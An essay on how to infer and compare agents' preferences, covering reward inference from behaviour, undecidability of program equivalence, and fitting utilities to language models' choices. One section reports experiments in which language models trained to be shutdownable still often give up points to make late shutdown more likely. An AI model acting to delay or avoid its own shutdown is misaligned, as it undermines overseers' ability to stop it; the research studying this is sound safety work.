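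The two accounts also differ about egoists, who think that everyone should do what is best for himself. Suppose Francis and Charles are both egoists, and holding Milan would be best for either of them. On Gibbard's account, each plans to take Milan if he is Francis and to take it if he is Charles. Their plans are the same, and carrying them out leads to war. (They could still disagree about other positions if they had different ideas about what is good for the people in them.)

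On Ayars's account, each king has decided both that Francis take Milan and that Charles take it. They can't both take it, so egoism in its usual form is incoherent. Ayars allows an egoist to retreat to the view that everyone should try to do what is best for himself. The two kings can coherently agree on this view, but they will still go to war.

Now suppose that the kings are egomaniacs instead, so that each thinks everyone should do what is best for him in particular. Their plans for the two positions are then different:

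| Planner | If Francis | If Charles |
|---|---|---|
| Either king, as an egoist | Take Milan | Take Milan |
| Francis, as an egomaniac | Take Milan | Leave it to Francis |
| Charles, as an egomaniac | Leave it to Charles | Take Milan |

Ayars's requirement has the odd result that an egomaniac's decisions are coherent but an egoist's are not. An egomaniacal Francis decides that he is to take Milan and that Charles is to leave it to him. Both kings can carry out these decisions, so they are coherent. But if Charles is an egomaniac too, the two disagree about what each king should do, whether we treat their judgements as plans or as decisions.

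## What an agent's choices reveal about its preference

To compare two agents' plans or verdicts we have to know them, and often we can observe only the agents' behaviour. A woman who takes tea when she could have had coffee probably prefers tea. But she may have picked up the wrong cup, or her doctor may have told her to avoid coffee. Watching her for longer would settle some of these doubts, and one might expect that a complete record of what she does and would do in every situation would settle them all.

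Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it wouldn't.

### One policy, many preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. The planner p turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all the agent's skill, habits and errors. The pair (p, R) fits a policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation would add nothing.

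Suppose the woman's whole policy is to take tea whenever she can choose between tea and coffee. At least three pairs fit it:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What she takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the drink with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-rational: takes the drink with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Reflex: takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea |

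With the rational planner, she wants tea and chooses it. With the anti-rational planner, she wants coffee but chooses tea every time. With the reflex planner and these rewards, she doesn't care what she drinks.

The reflex planner ignores rewards, so it fits any others equally well. Every reward function therefore fits every policy, given a suitable planner. This also holds for more complicated policies. If the woman drinks tea in the morning and coffee after lunch, we can assign a reward of 1 to each of these choices and 0 to everything else, and build the other two pairs in the same way.

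This is a problem for a machine meant to serve her the right drink. If it serves tea when she values tea at −1 and coffee at 1, she loses 2, the largest possible loss. If it tosses a coin, her expected loss is at most 1, and no other policy has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that, whatever the machine does, there is a reward function under which the loss is at least half the greatest possible.

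The same problem arises when we compare two people. Suppose a woman always chooses tea and a man always chooses coffee. If we treat her as rational and him as anti-rational, meaning that he chooses what he likes less, then both prefer tea. So whether two agents' choices match or differ, we can't tell if they share a preference unless we assume something about their planners, the processes that turn their preferences into choices.

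### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When many hypotheses fit the evidence, scientists usually favour the simplest, and an anti-rational planner may look like a needlessly complicated story. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then argue as follows:

1. We can compute the policy from any pair that fits it, by running the planner on the reward function. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
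2. We can build a reflex planner from the policy with a few lines of code. A few lines are also enough for a reward function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, together with a planner that takes the highest reward.
3. These pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.

None of these explanations is what we want. If the woman gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does, she can't make a mistake, and the same is true under the utility function that we can write down for any policy. With the anti-rational planner, everything she does is a mistake. A believable explanation would count only some of her actions as mistakes and identify which ones.

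An account like that needs a lot of detail, including the size of each of a person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that much of this information isn't in the policy, because judgements about what counts as a mistake vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of questions.

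If they are right, a preference for simplicity leads to the wrong answer. Suppose a reflex planner adds 100 bits to the description of the policy and a believable account adds 10,000. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's initial probability, the reflex planner starts out 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ times as likely as the believable account. Since both fit the policy perfectly, no observation can change this ratio.

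Simplicity also gives little help in telling a believable pair of planner and rewards from its opposite, in which the rewards have opposite signs and the planner pursues what it used to avoid. Reversing both takes only a short piece of code, so the two versions differ little in length. A strict rule could still choose between them based on a few bits, but which version is shorter depends on the programming language.

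Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the argument to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. The argument needs this restriction because, as they admit, the believable pair could be a single symbol in a contrived language. The restriction seems fair, because we could design such a language only if we already knew which pair was right.

### Assumptions about the planner

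We therefore need assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting reasonably. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People must already share some of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, so that better options are more likely but not certain. In the usual version, the woman takes tea with probability

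e^R(tea) / (e^R(tea) + e^R(coffee)).

If she takes tea 73% of the time, R(tea) is greater than R(coffee) by about 1. This rules out both the anti-rational planner and the reflex planner. But Armstrong and Mindermann think the assumption is too strong, because people's mistakes are often systematic. If she makes the same mistake every morning, it counts as something she wants under the formula.

Skalse and Abate study how much a policy reveals about the reward function once we assume a planner. Many reward functions usually still fit the policy, a problem they call partial identifiability. If the woman is perfectly rational and always takes tea, we learn only that R(tea) is greater than R(coffee). The rewards could be 1 and 0, or 1 and 0.99. If she is noisily rational but we don't know how noisy, she could choose tea 73% of the time because of a small difference in reward and little noise,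 or a large difference and a lot of noise.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since rescaling all the rewards doesn't change how she ranks anything. Observing her in new situations can reduce the rest. If she walks ten minutes for tea when there is coffee in the kitchen, she must prefer tea to coffee by more than she dislikes the walk. Skalse and Abate cite work showing that observations from several environments can narrow the range of possible rewards. Uncertainty about the planner is harder to reduce, because even knowing the complete policy leaves every reward function possible.

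The remaining ambiguity matters if a machine has to help the woman, because it then needs a reward function that matches what she actually wants. If the machine only has to imitate her, any reward function that leads to the same behaviour is enough.

The assumed planner will also be wrong in some respects. Suppose the woman prefers coffee by 0.1 but tends to take the cup on her left, where the tea always is. If this habit has the same effect as adding 0.3 to the reward for tea, it raises how often she takes tea from 47.5% to 55%. An observer who doesn't know about the habit will infer that she prefers tea by 0.2, although she actually prefers coffee.

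She would lose little in this case, because she hardly cares which drink she gets. She could lose much more from a mistake about her options. If the coffee machine was broken, her choice of tea doesn't show how much she wanted coffee, and she may have wanted it badly. Skalse and Abate cite work showing that errors about what an agent could have chosen are sometimes catastrophic. They also cite experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred rewards, although the errors shrank as the model improved.

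### Attributing preferences as a stance

Armstrong drew a stronger conclusion in a later essay, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. He argues that an agent's preferences are an interpretation we choose for some purpose, not a fact about the world.

He compares this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. To take this stance towards an object, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. This works well for a program that plays Go, but the laws of physics are better for predicting the path of a planet.

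Dennett aims to predict behaviour, but Armstrong wants to find out what people prefer so that a machine can satisfy those preferences. Armstrong argues that an account can predict a person's behaviour without identifying her preferences. The three accounts of the tea drinker all predict that she will take tea, so we can't use their predictive success to decide which drink to bring her.

People rarely notice this problem, because they understand each other by empathy. According to Armstrong, evolution gave us a single mechanism for understanding our own goals and predicting other people's actions, so the interpretation that comes naturally to us also predicts well. But that interpretation seems simple only to creatures that have the mechanism, much as "Thor is angry" seems a simpler explanation of lightning than electromagnetism does. A machine without the mechanism might predict everything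 people do and still conclude that they are fully rational, and Armstrong thinks the machine would not be wrong.

A commenter objected that his preference for a happy life over one of pure agony is a fact. He accepted that the numbers in a reward function are arbitrary, but compared them to a temperature scale. We could give hotter things lower numbers, and they would still be hotter. Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer would not attribute any particular preferences to us, and that it is enough for us to have them from our own point of view.

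The comparison with temperature works only if something other than the numbers determines the direction. With heat, we can check which of two blocks melts ice. With people, the commenter relied on an inner state of liking one thing more than another. Mentalists, who believe in such states, have good reason to reject the claim that a woman who always takes tea might be trying and failing to get coffee. A paperclip maximiser may not like anything, so it is less clear what would determine the direction of its preference.

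Even if Armstrong is right, we can compare two agents' preferences as long as we interpret both agents in the same way. Two people who always take tea agree whether we treat both as rational or both as anti-rational. The human and the maximiser disagree about the coil of wire on either interpretation. We can make them agree only by using a different planner for each, or by saying that neither wants anything and both act by reflex.

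### Looking inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann's result is about policies, and a program contains more than its policy. Suppose a program stores a number for each of two drinks and takes the drink with the higher number. If we swap the numbers, it will switch to the other drink. A program that takes tea by reflex has no such numbers to swap, so we can tell the two programs apart.

It is harder to rule out the reversed interpretation in this way. A program might store 1 for coffee and 0 for tea and take the drink with the lower number. We could say that it prefers coffee and always gets it wrong, but an engineer would probably call the numbers costs and say that the program works properly. To decide between these descriptions, we would have to know what the numbers do elsewhere in the program. (Researchers also look for stored values inside language models, where nobody has labelled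 them.)

We could also measure how goal-directed an agent is by how much better we can predict its actions if we assume it has a goal. Suppose tea is upstairs on fifty mornings and downstairs on another fifty, with coffee always on the other floor. If the woman always goes to the floor with the tea, we can predict all hundred choices by assuming she wants tea, but only fifty by assuming she likes going upstairs. The measure would be useless if we allowed a reward function that assigns 1 to whatever she does, because every agent would then get a perfect score. We also couldn't use it to tell whether she was pursuing tea or failing to avoid it, since both assumptions predict the same choices.

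### Preference as reliable choice

When someone is designing an agent, another approach is to define "preference" by the behaviour that matters for the design. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, does this:

- An agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would reliably choose X when offered the two.
- An agent lacks a preference between X and Y if and only if its choice between them would be random, sometimes X and sometimes Y.

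On this definition, the woman who always takes tea prefers tea, whichever planner she has. Thornley doesn't claim that people ordinarily use the word this way. He wants to build agents that won't resist being shut down, and for that purpose only their behaviour matters. The definition avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because it doesn't refer to a hidden reward function, but for the same reason we can't use it to determine whether the woman would be better off with coffee.

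Thornley's definition also treats some choices differently from the model of noisy rationality. Someone who takes tea 60% of the time has a mild preference for tea on the noisy model, but no preference on Thornley's definition. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) defend the definition in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* by saying that we would be inclined to describe this person as lacking a preference. That seems right for 60%, but less so for 99%, which the definition also counts as a lack of preference if the other 1% is genuinely random.

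### The improvement test

An agent can lack a preference in two ways. It may be indifferent, which means that it ranks the options exactly equal, or it may have a preferential gap, which means that it ranks neither option at least as high as the other. Thornley and colleagues distinguish these by whether a small improvement to one option tips the choice. With an example from Thornley's paper, the test goes like this:

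1. Offer the agent pistachio or mint ice cream many times. If it always takes the same one, it prefers that one, and the test is over.
2. If its choice varies, find an improved version of one option. Mint with chocolate chips will do, if the agent always takes it over plain mint.
3. Offer pistachio or mint with chocolate chips. If the choice still varies, the agent has a preferential gap between pistachio and mint.

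An agent that is indifferent between pistachio and plain mint would always choose mint with chocolate chips over pistachio in the last step. If it ranked pistachio equal to both kinds of mint, it would have to rank the two mints equal, but it always takes the one with chips over the plain one. Likewise, no utility function can represent an agent with a gap, because pistachio's utility would have to equal the utilities of both mints, which are different. An agent that always chooses the mint with chips over pistachio may still have a gap, since a smaller improvement to the mint might not have had the same effect.

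A very noisy agent can appear to have a gap when it doesn't. Suppose an agent chooses by the noisy formula and values plain mint at 0, pistachio at 2.5 and mint with chocolate chips at 5. It chooses mint with chips over plain mint 99.3% of the time, which would look reliable in a short experiment. It chooses pistachio over plain mint 92% of the time and over mint with chips 8% of the time, so its choice varies in both cases even though it has an ordinary utility function. We should therefore check how much the improvement shifts the odds, as well as whether the choice still varies.

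Making one option sufficiently better or worse usually closes a gap in a person's preferences. Thornley says he would take the pistachio if someone added raisins to the mint. He wants to train artificial agents with gaps that no improvement can close. They would have preferences between courses of events with the same shutdown time, but none between those with different shutdown times. A paperclip maximiser trained this way would choose 100 paperclips over 10 if shutdown came on Friday either way. It would choose at random between 10 paperclips with shutdown on Friday and 100 with shutdown on Saturday. An ordinary maximiser would take the 100, so the two agents have different preferences, although both care about paperclips.

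Thornley argues that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid exploitation by making a plan and sticking to it. Without a plan, someone with mint and chocolate chips might swap it for pistachio, then swap the pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than she started with. If she had a plan, she would refuse plain mint after giving up the mint with chips. But she would then reliably choose pistachio over plain mint, which counts as a preference on Thornley's definition, so the test has to offer the two options on their own rather than in a series of swaps.

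### Training agents to lack a preference

Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to choose in this way. In their main example, an agent moves around a small grid collecting coins. A run lasts 4 steps, or 8 if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. The reward for a coin is smaller if the agent has often chosen the same run length before, and larger if it hasn't. With their settings, the reward in the second run is about 0.95 times the basic amount if the agent repeats the first run's length, and about 1.05 times if it switches. The agent can't tell which run it is in, so it can't alternate between the two lengths and does best by choosing one at random.

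Entropy measures how randomly an agent chooses between two run lengths. It is 1 if the agent chooses both equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The trained agents had an average entropy of 0.99, compared with 0.20 for agents with an ordinary reward. The trained agents were nearly as good at collecting the most valuable coin available in a run of the chosen length, getting 90% of the possible value, compared with 94% for the ordinary-reward agents.

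The agents' choices in two other grids followed the pattern of a preferential gap:

| Options | Choice |
|---|---|
| Long run with a coin worth 1, or short run with a coin worth 1 | Random |
| Long run with a coin worth 2, or long run with a coin worth 1 | Reliably the coin worth 2 |
| Long run with a coin worth 2, or short run with a coin worth 1 | Random |

However, Thornley and colleagues trained separate agents for each grid, so no single agent made all three choices. They expect one agent trained on many grids would make all three.

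Each of these agents is a lookup table of probabilities for every move, so it has preferences under Thornley's definition even though it contains no ranking that helps produce its choices.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, applied the method to neural networks, including language models. In an October 2026 update to their LessWrong summary of the same name, they reported that the order of the options had partly caused some of their earlier language-model results. A model that always picks the first option on a list seems to choose at random if someone shuffles the list. They repeated the experiments with larger models and random orders, and checked that almost all of the variation remained when the order was fixed.

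In the new experiments, four language models chose when to be shut down and how good a piece of work to deliver. The trained models nearly always delivered the better work for the shutdown time they chose. They also varied the time, with entropy scores for that choice between 0.65 and 0.88. A fair coin would score about 0.90, because each estimate used only eight answers. Models trained with an ordinary reward instead scored at most 0.06.

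Cullen and colleagues then tested the models on gambles. In one example, a model has a 65% chance of early shutdown, with work that scores 3, and a 35% chance of late shutdown, with work that scores 9. By giving up 2 points in either case, it can raise the chance of late shutdown to 75% and its expected score from 5.1 to 5.5. An agent that had no preference about when it is shut down and also met Thornley's further conditions would not give up the points. The models trained to choose randomly gave them up in 66% to 93% of their answers, and those trained with an ordinary reward did so in 86% to 98%.

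When the gain from paying was small, one of the trained models paid in 45% of its answers, compared with 71% after ordinary training. More erratic answers alone would not explain a drop below 50%, because they would only move the rate towards an even split. The models also still paid in almost every case where doing so improved the work for at least one shutdown time and worsened it for none.

The effect was far from complete, though. The model with an entropy score of 0.88 chose between shutdown times almost at random, but in 75% of its answers it still paid to make late shutdown more likely.

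## Whether two programs can be checked for the same preference

If a program's choices leave doubt about its preference, we can also read its code. Whether comparing the code of two programs is enough to tell if they have the same preference depends on whether we compare their text, their method of computing, or their outputs.

Suppose a maximiser has a plan that yields 40 paperclips a day for five days. One program scores the plan by adding 40 five times, and another by multiplying 40 by 5. Both output 200, but they use different methods. Only renaming the variables in the first program would change its text but not its method.

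It is easy to check whether two programs have the same text. It is harder to define when they use the same method, and *Elementary Recursive Algorithms* notes that mathematicians and computer scientists have no generally accepted definition of an algorithm. The paper proposes a definition for one class of programs and outlines a proof that a procedure can decide whether two of them express the same algorithm. It is easy to define when two programs have the same outputs, but no procedure can check this for every pair of programs.

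People who verify neural networks also distinguish the text of a network's file from the network's outputs. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy et al., 2026) describes a standard language for stating questions about networks. A user can declare that two networks in a question are equal, but must then supply the same file for both, even if two different files would compute the same function.

### Why there is no general test

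Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, concerns questions about what a program computes, as opposed to how it is written. If the answer to such a question is yes for some programs and no for others, no procedure can answer it correctly for every program. For example, no procedure can tell for every program whether it squares its input, though it is easy to check whether a program's text contains the word "square".

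The theorem is about programs in general, including those that run forever on some inputs. Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, points out that the theorem is false for primitive recursive functions, a large class of functions whose computation always finishes. If a program always finishes, we can find out whether it returns 0 on input 5 by running it. The program of an agent that always acts also finishes every time, so we need a separate proof that no general test can compare two such agents.

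Suppose agent A responds to every input with either "donate" or "bend", and inputs can be of any length. Let M be any program at all. We build a second agent, B, which does the following:

1. Count the length of the input, n.
2. Run M for n steps.
3. If M hasn't halted by then, do what A would do.
4. If M has halted, do the opposite of what A would do.

B always responds, because it runs M for only a limited number of steps. If M never halts, B does what A does on every input. If M halts after k steps, B does the opposite of A on every input of length k or more. So A and B agree on every input exactly when M never halts.

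If we had a test for whether any two such agents always agree, we could use it on A and B to learn whether M ever halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so no such test exists.

The same construction works for rankings. Suppose one utility function assigns n paperclips the value n, and a second does the same unless M halts within n steps, in which case it assigns −n. If M never halts, the two functions are identical. If M halts after k steps, the first ranks k + 1 paperclips above k, and the second ranks k above k + 1. So no general procedure can test whether two programs rank outcomes alike, and Nesov was right to expect the same for his test of verdicts.

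M could be a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists. Anyone who could tell whether A and B always agree could tell whether Goldbach was right. A difference between A and B would also be hard to find by testing. If M halts after a million steps, B matches A on every input shorter than a million characters.

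If two agents that always respond differ, we will eventually discover it by trying one input after another, but if they agree, the search never ends. Programs that may run forever are harder to compare, because when one has answered and the other is still running, we don't know whether to keep waiting. Matos gives the exact degree of difficulty of comparing such programs, which implies that no method can reliably confirm even that two of them differ.

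Sometimes we can see that two programs always agree even though a given formal theory can't prove it. *Non-Obfuscated Unprovable Programs & Many Resultant Subtleties* (Case and Ralston, 2016) shows how to build such a pair. The construction uses a formal theory that includes arithmetic and proves only true statements. Given an agent A, we build an agent C that, on each input, searches for a limited time for a proof in this theory that C and A always agree. The search runs longer on larger inputs. If C finds a proof, it does something different from A. Otherwise it does what A does.

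If there were a proof, C would find it on every large enough input and depart from A, so the theory would have proved something false. Therefore there is no proof, the search always fails, and C always does what A does. We can see this because we assumed that the theory proves only truths, which such a theory can't prove about itself. C is only slightly longer and slower than A, so the difficulty doesn't come from complicated code.

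### Cases that can be checked

These results rule out a test that works for every pair of programs, but many particular pairs are manageable. An exact copy is the easiest case, since identical programs in identical states give identical outputs. (Two copies may still rank outcomes differently if each counts only its own paperclips.)

If two programs have few possible inputs, we can compare them on every one. *From Constraints to Causality* (2026) does this for a tiny neural network and its translation into a Petri net, a kind of diagram for modelling processes step by step. The network has two inputs, each −1 or 1, so there are four cases, and the two versions agree on all of them. Showing that the translation works for every network would require a general theorem.

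With larger programs, we can sometimes prove that each step of one matches a step of the other. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes EMERGE, a tool that does this for language models. Its example is GPT-2, which the libraries HuggingFace Transformers and vLLM implement differently. One library stores a table of weights with its rows and columns swapped, and the two use different operations to get the same result.

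EMERGE runs both implementations and finds places where the intermediate numbers match. It generates a rule that would explain each match, tries to confirm the rule, and then treats the two steps as equal. If it can link the final outputs this way, it reports that the implementations are equivalent. It detected 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 previously unknown problems, which developers later confirmed.

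EMERGE proves some of its rules formally but can only test others on random inputs, because it can't analyse the specialised routines they involve. So it may report that two implementations are equivalent without having proved it. It also stops after a set number of rounds, so a failure to link the outputs doesn't prove that the implementations differ. The two implementations it compares use the same trained weights. Comparing two models that different firms trained separately is much harder, because they may have no matching steps.

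A language model accepts inputs only up to some maximum length, so we could in principle compare two models on every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 50,000^1,000, or about 10^4,699, inputs of exactly 1,000 tokens. A computer checking a trillion of them per second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^30.

If two models agree on 3,000 inputs drawn at random from some source, we can be about 95% confident that they disagree on less than 0.1% of inputs from that source. That may be good enough for spelling correction, but it is less reassuring if one of the models behaves differently only when the input contains a particular rare phrase.

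Another option is to prove something weaker than full agreement. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares a network with a smaller part of itself and verifies that their scores for each option differ by at most a tolerance, δ, on every input close to a given one. Similar scores can still lead to different choices. With a δ of 0.1, one program might score donating at 5.00 and bending at 4.95, while the other scores them at 4.92 and 5.03. The two programs are guaranteed to make the same choice only if the first program's scores are more than 2δ apart.

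### What an output means

All these methods compare outputs as symbols. Suppose three machines can each print 1 or 0, and a hospital has just asked for wire:

| Machine | What 1 does | What 0 does | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Delivers the coil | Bends the coil | 1 | Delivered |
| Second | Bends the coil | Delivers the coil | 1 | Bent |
| Third | Bends the coil | Delivers the coil | 0 | Delivered |

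We have to know what the programs' outputs do before we can compare their preferences. The first two machines give the same output but do opposite things, and the third does the same thing as the first despite giving a different output.

MacAskill (2019) uses a similar case against functional decision theory in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Under this theory of rational choice, an agent should ask which output of its decision function would have the best results. As Levinstein and Soares explain in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the theory treats every implementation of the same function as giving the same result as a matter of logic, not because one causes another. An agent in Newcomb's problem, for example, should take into account that the predictor may be computing the same function. The theory therefore requires that there be a fact about whether two physical processes compute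 the same function.

MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign country that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. For 2 + 3, the first shows 5 and the second shows −5. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the second calculator computes the negative of the sum. If people in the foreign country use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, both calculators compute the sum and display it differently. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which algorithm the foreign calculator is running.

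One could reply that we can predict either display from the other, which may be enough for functional decision theory. It isn't enough for comparing preferences, because an agent that scores every plan with the opposite sign might have exactly the opposite preference. Unlike a calculator, though, an agent acts on its scores. If one machine scores bending at 100, another scores it at −100, and both bend the wire whenever they can, the minus sign is probably just notation. (This assumes that neither machine is trying to do what it likes least, a possibility that Armstrong and Mindermann show we can't exclude from behaviour alone.)

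In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a more general worry, that almost any object runs almost any program if we may pair its physical states with the program's states however we like. Suppose a cooling rock passes through four distinct states in four minutes. We could pair the first and third states with "wait" and the second and fourth with "bend wire", and say that the rock is running a simple paperclip program. We could also pair the first two with "wait" and the last two with "deliver wire". The rock would then have the preferences of both the human and the maximiser, and other pairings would give it anyone else's.

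MacAskill mentions a related problem for functional decision theory. If part of the US economy happened to match an agent's algorithm under some pairing, the agent would have to reason as if its decision also changed the economy.

David Chalmers replied to Putnam in the 1990s that a pairing must fit both what the object did and what it would have done if it had been in a different state or received a different input. The rock fails this test because nothing about it ensures that it would have delivered wire if the hospital had asked. Chalmers also required separate parts of the program's state, such as the numbers in its memory, to correspond to separate parts of the object.

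These conditions exclude the rock but don't decide between the two readings of the foreign calculator, because both correctly describe what it would show for any sum we type in. Stoica objects in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?* that Chalmers's notion of computation isn't the one computer science uses, because programmable computers would be impossible if a machine had to share the internal structure of whatever it computes. Even if this is right, someone comparing preferences can still require that shared structure, since the aim is to compare agents, not to define computation.

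### Errors and different questions

We also need an interpretation before we can say that a program has made a mistake. *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* (Yudkowsky, 2008) points out that if we know how two calculators work, we can tell that they will give the same answer to 19 × 103 before we know that the answer is 1957. We would expect a hundred calculators to agree even if each did the multiplication in a different way, because they are all answering the same question.

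Suppose a cosmic ray hits one calculator and makes it show 1959. The calculator still follows the laws of physics. Yudkowsky says we call the answer wrong because the calculator no longer fits our model of it. One could also say that it has correctly answered a different question.

Yudkowsky thinks moral judgement is similar. If two people disagree about which wire to cut to disarm a bomb, one of them may have reasoned badly or be wrong about the wiring, or they may be using the same word for different standards. The same ambiguity applies to the rival maximiser with faulty arithmetic. It sometimes makes mistakes if we think of it as a machine for maximising paperclips, but never does if we think of its preference as whatever its circuits compute.

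A commenter named Richard asked what makes one of these descriptions correct, since the physical facts fit both. Another commenter suggested that a person who has miscalculated will accept a correction, while people with different standards will go on disagreeing. Richard replied that different corrections might lead the same person to different final views, and then there would be no fact about which view was the person's own. He also worried that nobody could be stubbornly wrong by this test, because once someone stopped responding to arguments, even their contradictions would count as part of their standard.

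The suggestion works better for the maximiser. If an engineer repairs its arithmetic and it then agrees with the original about every plan, we have good reason to call the earlier choices mistakes. But the engineer chose which part to repair by assuming the maximiser was supposed to add correctly.

### Whether different code can have the same preference

A commenter on LessWrong said that even a difference in source code seemed to make it very hard to work out how two agents should deal with each other. Nesov replied by asking where the commenter thought preference was located, and described preference as a property of the source code, or a way of looking at it.

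The commenter agreed that agents with different preferences must have different code, but thought that agents with the same preference could also have different code, since they might differ only in how they represent their inputs. The commenter expected the difficulty to disappear if each agent could read the other's code. In general this isn't enough, because agent A could read all of B's code and still be unable to work out whether M halts. The agents would also need to find a proof that their preferences match.

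Nesov expected almost every difference in code to be a difference in preference, except in parts that play no role in the algorithm. He counted how a program computes as well as what it visibly does. On this view, renaming a variable presumably leaves a preference unchanged, but replacing repeated addition with multiplication changes it. The original maximiser and its rival would have different preferences even if they agreed about every plan.

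This is hard to reconcile with Nesov's test of verdicts. It is also hard to reconcile with his idea of a syntactic preference, because two programs could rank their strategies in the same order but compute that order differently. But he added that what a program does needn't be what it prefers, so he wasn't simply equating preference with behaviour.

Comparing verdicts seems a better way to tell whether two agents share a preference than comparing methods. If every difference in method counted, a woman's preference would change slightly when she learned a quicker way to do sums. The stricter view, that the methods must also match, makes more sense as advice for copying a preference without understanding it, because it is safest to keep all the code when nobody knows which parts matter.

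### Programs with different architectures

If the agents have different inputs and actions, comparing them requires a map that pairs each agent's inputs and actions with the other's, and whether they agree can depend on the map. Suppose one program copies its input, which is 0 or 1, and another reverses it. There are two ways to pair their inputs and two ways to pair their outputs, which makes four maps, and the programs agree under only two of them.

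We can choose between the maps if we know what the inputs and outputs are connected to. A human hand that gives away a coil and a machine's hatch that releases one have much the same effect, so it makes sense to pair them. But this compares the agents by their effects on the world, so we need a description of the world that suits both.

Two neural networks can also differ internally and still give the same output for every input. Suppose a small network has an input x and two hidden units, whose values it uses to calculate its output. The first unit calculates max(0, 2x), the second calculates max(0, −x), and the output is 3 times the first plus 5 times the second. If we swap the two units along with their connections, the list of weights changes from (2, −1, 3, 5) to (−1, 2, 5, 3), but the output is the same for every x. For example, it is still 6 when x is 1 and 5 when x is −1.

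A layer of 1,000 hidden units can be arranged in more than 10^2,567 orders without changing the function the network computes. Comparing two networks weight by weight is therefore as misleading as comparing two reward functions number by number.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), drawing on work covered by a 2025 survey, distinguishes two kinds of similarity between networks. Functional similarity is how close their output probabilities are, while representational similarity is how alike their activations are, the numbers that units inside the network produce. The paper aims to let a customer check that a company has run the model it promised. Its method starts from the intuition that if two models give very different outputs on the same kinds of input, their internal computations must also differ in many places.

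That may be true of most pairs of models, but it can fail for exactly the differences that matter to preferences. Suppose two networks have the same two hidden units, one for whether the hospital has wire and one for how many hundreds of paperclips there are:

| Outcome | Activations in both networks | First network's score | Second network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital gets the coil | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
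| Coil becomes 100 paperclips | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Coil stays in a drawer | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The first network uses the first activation as its score, and the second network uses the second. Their hidden activations match perfectly on any measure of similarity, but their scores favour different answers to whether the hospital should get the coil. If each network picks the outcome with the highest score, one acts like the human and the other like the maximiser.

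Similar activations are still useful evidence that two networks distinguish the same things, which makes it easier to translate between their concepts. To learn whether they also rank those things alike, we would have to find out how each network's activations affect its choices. Similar outputs are more direct evidence about choices, but an average over many inputs can hide disagreement about a few. Two models could give nearly identical answers about cooking, history and grammar but differ about who should get the wire.

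## Comparing the preferences of language models

Nobody can compare two language models on every input, so researchers ask each model to choose between options. They then fit a utility function to each model's choices and compare the functions.

### From choices to utilities

A researcher offers a model the same two options many times and counts how often it takes each one. She does this for many pairs, then looks for the utilities, one per option, that best fit all the counts. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which we have already used for the noisily rational tea drinker. It gives the probability of choosing X over Y as

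e^θ(X) / (e^θ(X) + e^θ(Y)),

where θ(X) and θ(Y) are the utilities of the two options. The gap θ(X) − θ(Y) is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing X. If a model chooses X over Y 70% of the time, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

If the model chooses X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 70% of the time, the gap in utility between X and Z should be about 1.69, and the model should choose X over Z about 84% of the time. If it doesn't, no utilities fit all three percentages exactly. With fifty options, the same fifty utilities have to fit the choices for all 1,225 pairs.

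The size of a gap depends partly on the temperature, which the model's operator sets. A language model scores every possible next token and picks one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. The temperature controls how much the scores matter. If the model answers with a single token, halving the temperature doubles the gap, so a 70% choice becomes an 84% choice. The ranking stays the same, so comparing two models' rankings is safer than comparing the sizes of their gaps.

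Many models also favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. Suppose a model takes X 90% of the time when X comes first and 40% of the time when X comes second. The log odds of taking X are 2.20 and −0.41. If position shifts the log odds towards the first option by the same amount in both orders, averaging the two numbers cancels this shift of 1.30 and leaves 0.90 in favour of X. Without the shift, the model would take X about 71% of the time.

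Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made this approach well known in *Utility Engineering*. They described two outcomes to a model, asked which it preferred, and fitted utilities to the answers with a formula closely related to Bradley–Terry. They found that the choices of current models fit a utility function surprisingly well, that the fit improves as models get larger, and that the utilities of larger models are more alike.

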